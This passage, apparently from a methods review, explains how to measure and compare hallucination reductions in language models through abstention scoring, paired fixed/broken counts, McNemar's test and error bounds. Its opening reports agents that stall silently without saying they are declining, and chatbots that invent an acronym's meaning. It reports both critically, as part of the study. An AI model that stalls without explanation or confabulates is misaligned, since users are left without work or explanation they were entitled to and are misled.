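It also matters whether the model tells the user that it is declining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks that agents should sometimes refuse to carry out. In 17.8 per cent of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no critical action but never said that it was abstaining. The benchmark counts this as a failure because a silent stall gives the user nothing to act on. Counting silent stalls as successes would have raised Kimi K2.5's score by 24.1 percentage points.

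When a model declines to answer, it should state what is missing, give the reliable part of the answer, or ask for the detail that would settle the question. When asked in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, three popular chatbots each made up a different expansion instead of asking where the user had seen it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring responses as right, wrong or no answer does not distinguish a helpful request for context from a bare "I don't know". A firm can have people mark separately whether each refusal helped.

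### Errors with no sign of doubt

Every method here needs some signal that separates wrong answers from right ones. A common misconception may give no such signal, because a model can repeat it consistently and confidently, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* warns. Raising the threshold for answering would then remove right answers before it removed the misconception.

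Some confident errors still carry a signal that the model is unsure. When Kim and colleagues invited the model to say "I don't know", it expressed doubt on most of the questions it had confidently answered wrong. For the rest, the system needs evidence from outside the model, such as a reliable document that contradicts the answer. To estimate how many errors abstention can't remove, a tester can take the wrong answers in the highest confidence band and check whether any other available signal ranks them below the right answers in that band. If none does, abstention will not remove those errors at an acceptable coverage.

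### Whether developers have changed their scoring

Some prominent tests now penalize errors, and Anthropic reported a net score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. But many well-known tests have not changed. In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found that four widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, still gave no credit for abstaining. All four are old and easy for today's leading models, so they probably have little influence on the newest ones. The tests in the review by Kalai and colleagues are better evidence, but the review dates from mid-2025.

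It is harder to show that scoring has changed the models. GPT-5-mini abstains far more than o4-mini, but OpenAI released GPT-5-mini a month before the preprint that called for new scoring rules. Developers may also have made models more cautious because customers complained about false answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that abstains well when a test announces its penalties may still guess in an ordinary conversation. A tester can measure this by asking the same questions with and without the stated rule and comparing wrong answers and coverage.

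## Comparing methods and judging whether a reduction is complete

Suppose one vendor reports that search cut its model's errors by 40 per cent, and another reports the same reduction from tuning. If they used different questions and models, a buyer can't tell which method works better, or how many errors would remain after using both.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison meets five conditions:

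- *Same questions.* Every system answers the same new questions, so none of them gets an easier set.
- *Same base model.* Search, voting and tuning all start from one model. To test size, the developer adds a larger model from the same family.
- *Equal coverage.* The tester compares the systems at a coverage that all of them can reach.
- *Equal cost.* The fair rival to a vote of five is a single model with the same computing budget.
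- *Alone and combined.* Four methods, each on or off, give 16 systems to test.

Two methods are hard to compare at equal cost when a developer pays for one once and for the other with every question. If tuning costs $20,000 and search costs one cent per question, the two cost the same after two million questions. A firm that handles 100,000 questions a year would take 20 years to reach that total, so the tester should state how many questions are expected.

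Comparing sixteen systems also means testing 120 pairs. If all the systems were equally good, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would still report about six differences. Holm's method guards against this by comparing the smallest p-value with 5 per cent divided by 120, the next smallest with 5 per cent divided by 119, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) scored six open models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claiming one model beats another requires both this kind of correction and question-by-question pairing.

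### What direct comparisons have found

Published comparisons cover only part of this grid. One of the widest is in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained small open models to abstain when unsure and tested them with and without retrieved documents. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-7B over four sets of questions, with the last two columns calculated from the published rates.

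| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 73% |
| Retrieval only | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 | 55% |
| Training only | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 41% |
| Both | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 28% |

Training without retrieval ranks best if only wrong answers are counted, but it answers fewer than a third of the questions. Combining training with retrieval gives twice as many right answers and about two more wrong ones.

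Much of the error reduction from adding training to retrieval also comes from lower coverage. If the untrained model with retrieval had skipped questions at random until it answered only 52 in 100, it would have given about 28.5 wrong answers per 100 questions. So of the 32 errors that training removed, about 18 disappeared because the model answered fewer questions, and about 14 because it chose better which questions to answer or answered them better.

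Results for tuning depend heavily on which version of the method is used. With retrieval on, Llama 3.1 8B gave 54.1 wrong answers per 100 questions before training and 18.8 after it. Direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of pairs left 51.1 wrong answers per 100. Repeating it with fresh pairs reduced the figure to 31.7 in the third round, but it rose to 42.8 in the fourth. A comparison of retrieval with preference optimisation could therefore favour either one. Chaduvula and colleagues found that ordinary preference tuning even raised Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate, from 18.2 to 23.8 per cent.

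Wei and colleagues also tried voting, which takes the most common of several answers, on one of the question sets. It reduced the untrained model's errors but helped much less after training that rewarded only accuracy. That training had almost stopped the model from abstaining.

Studies disagree about how model size and retrieval interact. In *Less LLM, More Documents* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter model with four times as many documents to search outperformed a 4-billion-parameter model. *M4-RAG* (2025), which used questions about images, found that retrieval helped less as models grew. But in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), better search queries produced modest gains on knowledge questions, and these gains were larger for bigger models. Both results could be true, since a larger model needs fewer documents but may use them better.

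In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) tested agreement among agents by comparing a single model with a panel, a debate and a two-layer hierarchy. They used four models and three medical tasks with 200 items each, and checked the claims in the written reasoning as well as the final answer. Of the 36 comparisons with a single model, 4 showed a clear fall in hallucination and 8 a clear rise. Chance alone would produce about two clear changes in either direction. GPT-5.4-mini accounted for all four falls and none of the rises.

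The choice of model affected the hallucination rate much more than collaboration did. On exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 15.3 per cent and Llama 3.2 3B one of 29.7 per cent, and no form of collaboration changed either by more than 5.3 points. Going from three agents to seven made little difference. The groups also used several times as many model calls as the single model, so they would probably have compared less favourably if both had used the same number. Yet the groups beat the single model on the task itself in 23 of the 36 comparisons, so a better score for final answers is weak evidence of fewer false statements in the reasoning.

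*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) compared how well retrieval and self-refinement, in which a model reviews its own draft, reduce the rate at which models invent software packages for the Rust programming language. Self-refinement lowered the rate for every model tested, by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Retrieval's gains were smaller and less consistent, possibly because the search often returned the wrong material.

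None of these studies compares all four methods at the same coverage and budget. Wei and colleagues trained models with at most 70 billion parameters, so how tuning compares with retrieval in today's leading models is unknown. They also report overall rates, which don't show how many correct answers each method lost.

### Fixed and newly broken answers

Suppose a system gives 200 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, and 120 after the developer adds a new method. The developer reports a 40 per cent reduction. A record of each question shows more:

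| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The method fixed 110 of the 200 old errors, or 55 per cent, but made 30 correct answers wrong. That leaves 120 errors, a quarter of them new. If the developer could tell when to keep the old answer, the total would fall to 90, even if the method fixed no more of the old errors.

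A method could also produce the same drop from 200 to 120 errors by fixing 80 and breaking nothing, or by fixing all 200 and breaking 120 answers that were previously correct. In the last case, none of the original errors remain, and the method introduced all 120 of the current ones. The three systems need different repairs.

In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced a keyword search engine with newer ones. On 3,452 questions, one replacement found a relevant passage for 1,422 questions where the old engine had failed, and missed one for 63 where the old engine had succeeded. Merging the old engine's results with those of another replacement cut that replacement's losses from 97 to 23, but also lowered its net gain from 1,177 to 873. The merger gave up about five gains for each loss it prevented. These figures measure whether a relevant passage was found, not whether the question was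 answered correctly.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found that adding search to a model with 7 billion parameters fixed about 65 wrong answers per 1,000 questions but made about 95 correct answers wrong. When the passages were certain to contain the answer, search fixed about 119 and broke 77. The scoring marked some correct but wordy answers wrong, so some of the answers counted as broken were probably correct. The models were also small and compressed, and leading models seem much less fragile. In *IRB* (2026), wrong search results lowered the number of correct answers but did not add hallucinations, and models that already had the right information mostly kept to it.

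### The paired test

A difference between two totals could be luck. McNemar's test checks this for two systems that answered the same questions:

1. Set aside the questions that both systems got right or both got wrong, because they carry no information about a difference.
2. Count the fixed answers, *b*, and the broken ones, *c*.
3. Assume that the method makes no difference on average. Each changed answer is then equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss.
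4. Calculate the probability that *b* + *c* tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts.

With 110 fixes and 30 breaks, this probability is less than one in a billion. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses this exact version. For large counts, an approximation gives nearly the same result, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026):

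*χ*² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

Here it gives 79²/140, or 44.6, while anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

The size of the gain matters more than its significance. Irankhah and Arif give the variance of the net gain among *n* questions, which simplifies to

*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*.

In the example, the variance is 140 − 6.4, or 133.6. Its square root is 11.6, and 1.96 times that is about 23, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 57 to 103 fewer errors. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would widen the interval to between 48 and 112 fewer errors.

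A significant result shows that a method fixed more answers than it broke, but many errors may remain. A method can also change many answers without producing a significant result. If it fixed 110 answers and broke 110, it would show no net effect, even though answers to more than a fifth of the questions had switched between correct and incorrect.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

Some answers change from one run to the next even when the model, prompt and documents stay the same. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) kept the model and prompt fixed and made the collection of searchable documents about seven times larger. Accuracy on 400 questions fell by only 1.5 points, but 21.1 per cent of answers differed in meaning between a run before the expansion and a run after it. Two runs on the same documents also differed on 10.9 per cent of questions, so the larger collection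 accounted for only about half of the changes. On 40 questions, the two runs before the expansion agreed with each other, as did the two runs after it, but the answer changed between the two periods.

In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose that a second run of the old system fixes 20 answers and breaks 20 others by chance. Then perhaps only about 90 of the 110 fixes and 10 of the 30 breaks are due to the new method. The net gain is still 80, but the method probably breaks far fewer answers than it first seemed to. To separate the method's effects from chance, the tester should run both systems several times and count an answer as fixed or broken only if the change is consistent across runs.

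Rerunning only the 200 questions that the old system failed is especially misleading. Even an unchanged system would answer 20 of them correctly the second time, and the test cannot detect questions that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong.

Repeating runs on the same questions does not add independent questions. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) had five pairs of runs for each programming task and acknowledged that McNemar's test wrongly treats these pairs as independent, so it also reported how many tasks improved and how many got worse.

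People should also read the answers that a method makes worse. *ROZA Graphs* (2026) reports that a new retrieval system fixed the answers to 60 of 1,100 questions and made 21 worse. Most of those 21 fell below the pass mark because their wording differed too much from the answer key.

### Errors that start to vary with the wording

A method can also change an error without removing it. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested this for retrieval in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, using 16 open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia. They asked each question in ten wordings and called the answer consistent if two randomly chosen wordings had at least a 0.8 chance of producing the same choice. In practice, this requires the same choice under at least nine of the ten wordings. They then classified each question as consistently right, consistently wrong or variable.

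With retrieval, many more questions got consistently correct answers. Retrieval also turned many consistent errors into variable ones, and a smaller number of variable answers into consistent errors. In Kim and colleagues' terms, some confabulations probably became semantic illusions, but only where at least one wording of the question now produced the right answer.

The likely cause is that rewording a question can change which document the search finds. With Llama 3 8B Instruct on one of the two sets, rewording led to a different document for 27 per cent of the questions the model consistently answered correctly and 73 per cent of those where its answers varied. One question concerned a bar owner named Tarracino. Without search, the model nearly always chose an option that gave his retirement year as 1992. With search, some wordings found a document with the correct year, 1989, and the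 model then answered correctly. Other wordings did not find the document, and the error remained.

A test that uses only one wording of each question can't detect whether a fix works for only some wordings. Suppose a model used to answer 50 questions wrong under all ten wordings and now answers each one correctly under six of the ten. A test that picks one wording at random for each question will show about 30 fixes, although the model answers none of the 50 correctly under every wording.

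The change may still be useful, because voting can correct an error that varies but not a consistent one. A system that reworded each question, searched again for each version and took a vote might fix errors that neither search nor voting fixes alone. Ganesh and colleagues did not test this. Their models are old, their search engine matched keywords, and they did not check that the automatic rewordings kept the meaning, so today's systems may vary less.

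### Why separate gains do not add up

Suppose that, of 200 errors, search alone fixes 100 and voting alone fixes 60. A developer who adds the two expects 160 fixes and 40 remaining errors. But if 40 of the errors are ones that either method can fix, the combination fixes

100 + 60 − 40 = 120,

and 80 errors remain. Once search is in place, voting contributes 20 fixes instead of 60, for the same cost.

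If the two methods fixed errors independently, the expected overlap would be 100 × 60/200, or 30. An overlap of 40 suggests that both tend to fix the same easy errors, such as those on facts that the model has only partly learned. Using both methods together can also fix more errors than the sum of their separate results, because some errors need both. A tester can therefore learn the combined effect only by running the combination.

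The gains from some methods overlap by design. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) builds its training pairs from claims that recur across several sampled answers, so a model tuned this way already has part of the benefit of voting across samples.

Wei and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 with retrieval on, and the effects of model size and training overlapped almost completely. The figures for correct answers and abstentions can be calculated from their published scores.

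| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 45.1 | 45.4 | 9.5 |
| 32 billion, untrained | 56.2 | 27.1 | 16.7 |
| 3 billion, trained | 38.1 | 16.2 | 45.7 |
| 32 billion, trained | 58.2 | 18.2 | 23.6 |

Using a larger model removed 18 errors, training the small model removed 29, and doing both removed 27. After training, the larger model still answered 20 more questions correctly than the small one, mostly questions that the small one declined.

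Combining models can have a similar limit. Jang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini, instead of Llama 3.2 3B, write the final answer from Llama's drafts. The rate of claims that contradicted known facts fell from 14.8 to 4.4 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2 per cent, so using the drafts gave no improvement on this measure.

### What counts as a complete reduction

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports wide agreement that the realistic goal is to reduce hallucination, not to remove it completely. That is probably right for all errors together, but complete removal is a reasonable goal for a narrow class, such as citations of nonexistent papers, if the claim is precise enough to test. A reduction is *complete* if the system makes no errors of a named class on fresh questions, at a stated coverage and within a stated bound.

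A claim that a method reduces errors tells readers almost nothing unless it includes coverage, the share of questions the model answered. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that graded answers during training with a simple rule, the resulting system gave wrong answers in 3.6 per cent of its replies, gave no right answers, and declined to answer the rest.

The bound is necessary because no finite test can prove a rate of exactly zero. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

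*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

Finding no errors in 300 trials therefore supports an error rate below about 1 per cent, and supporting a rate below 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 error-free trials. A single error disproves the claim that no errors remain, but one error in about 470 trials still supports a rate below 1 per cent. If the bound is on the error rate among answers given, only answered questions count as trials, so a system that answers 60 per cent of questions needs 500 questions to produce 300 trials.

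A perfect score on a small test can be weak evidence that a method removes errors. *Beyond Component Strength* (Krishnan, 2025) reports a hallucination rate of 0 per cent for a retrieval system on 25 questions. The system declined to answer 40 per cent of them, so the result rests on 15 answers, and the upper bound on the true rate is about 18 per cent.

Finding no errors also means little if they were rare to begin with. Suppose a system used to make 3 errors of some class per 1,000 answers. Even if the new method does nothing, a test of 300 answers has a 41 per cent chance of finding none. The tester needs to show that the old system fails on the same kind of question often enough for the test to detect a difference.

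The developer also should not keep testing until a test shows no errors. A system with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through a 300-question test without an error, but a 14 per cent chance of doing so in at least one of three such tests. If the developer corrects the errors found in a failed test, the next test needs new questions.

### Repeated questions, shifted use and imperfect judges

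If 300 answers come from 30 facts in ten wordings each, they are worth fewer than 300 independent trials. If the system gets each fact either right under every wording or wrong under every wording, there are only 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5 per cent instead of 1. When errors are partly correlated across wordings, the formula for the effective votes of a panel of judges also gives the effective number of answers per fact. With a correlation of 0.5, ten answers are worth about 1.8 independent ones, so the 300 answers are worth about 55 trials and the bound is about 5 per cent. Several wordings are still worth testing, but the bound should be based on the number of different facts.

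The bound also covers only questions like those in the test. Suppose 5 per cent of next year's questions concern a law that changed after the test, and the system gets a fifth of them wrong. These errors alone add 1 percentage point to the overall error rate, ten times a bound of 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning tends to generalise poorly to unseen subjects, according to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), so tuned models are particularly exposed. In a system with search, the documents can change even if the questions do not, as in Ning's test. A developer should therefore repeat the test with new questions after each large update to the documents.

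If the judge catches only half of all false answers, zero flags in 3,000 trials supports an error rate below 0.2 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent supported by a judge that catches them all. If it always misses one kind of error, perhaps because it makes the same mistake as the system, the trials provide no bound for that kind. People therefore have to check a random sample of the answers that passed. They also have to check every flag, because the judge flags some correct answers.

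Judges can disagree about the error rate by more than the bound itself. Wei and colleagues had three models grade the same answers and got error rates of 18.2, 19.4 and 20.2 per cent. This two-point spread hardly matters for a training method that removed 24 errors per 100 questions, but it is twenty times a bound of 0.1 per cent. Checkers also need to label replies consistently. In Krishnan's test, one checker counted ten replies of "I don't have enough information" as abstentions, while another counted them as unsupported claims, which produced an apparent hallucination rate of 40 per cent.

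### Results that would decide a claim

The table shows these tests for one named class of errors, with a bound of 0.1 per cent. People confirm the verdicts. A single confirmed error refutes a claim of complete reduction. The results in the last column would refute even a claim of partial reduction.

| Method | Partial reduction | Complete reduction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | The larger model, or longer reasoning, fixes more answers than it breaks at equal coverage, but some errors remain | No errors on 3,000 fresh facts, including rare ones and reversed questions, at the stated coverage | The fall in errors disappears at equal coverage |
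| Retrieval | Search fixes more answers than it breaks over repeated runs, but some errors remain, with the system's own search or with gold passages | No errors on 3,000 fresh facts in any tested wording, using the current documents, at the stated coverage | Stable breaks equal or outnumber stable fixes |
| Agreement | The group makes fewer errors than the best single model at equal cost and coverage, but its members still share some wrong answers | No wrong answer wins the vote on 3,000 fresh questions, at the stated coverage | The best single model does as well with the same computation |
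| Preference optimisation | A checker not used in training finds fewer false claims and no loss of true ones, but some errors remain | No errors in 3,000 answers about different facts, on subjects absent from the tuning data, at the stated coverage | Only the training checker finds an improvement, or the untuned model matches it when told to answer less |
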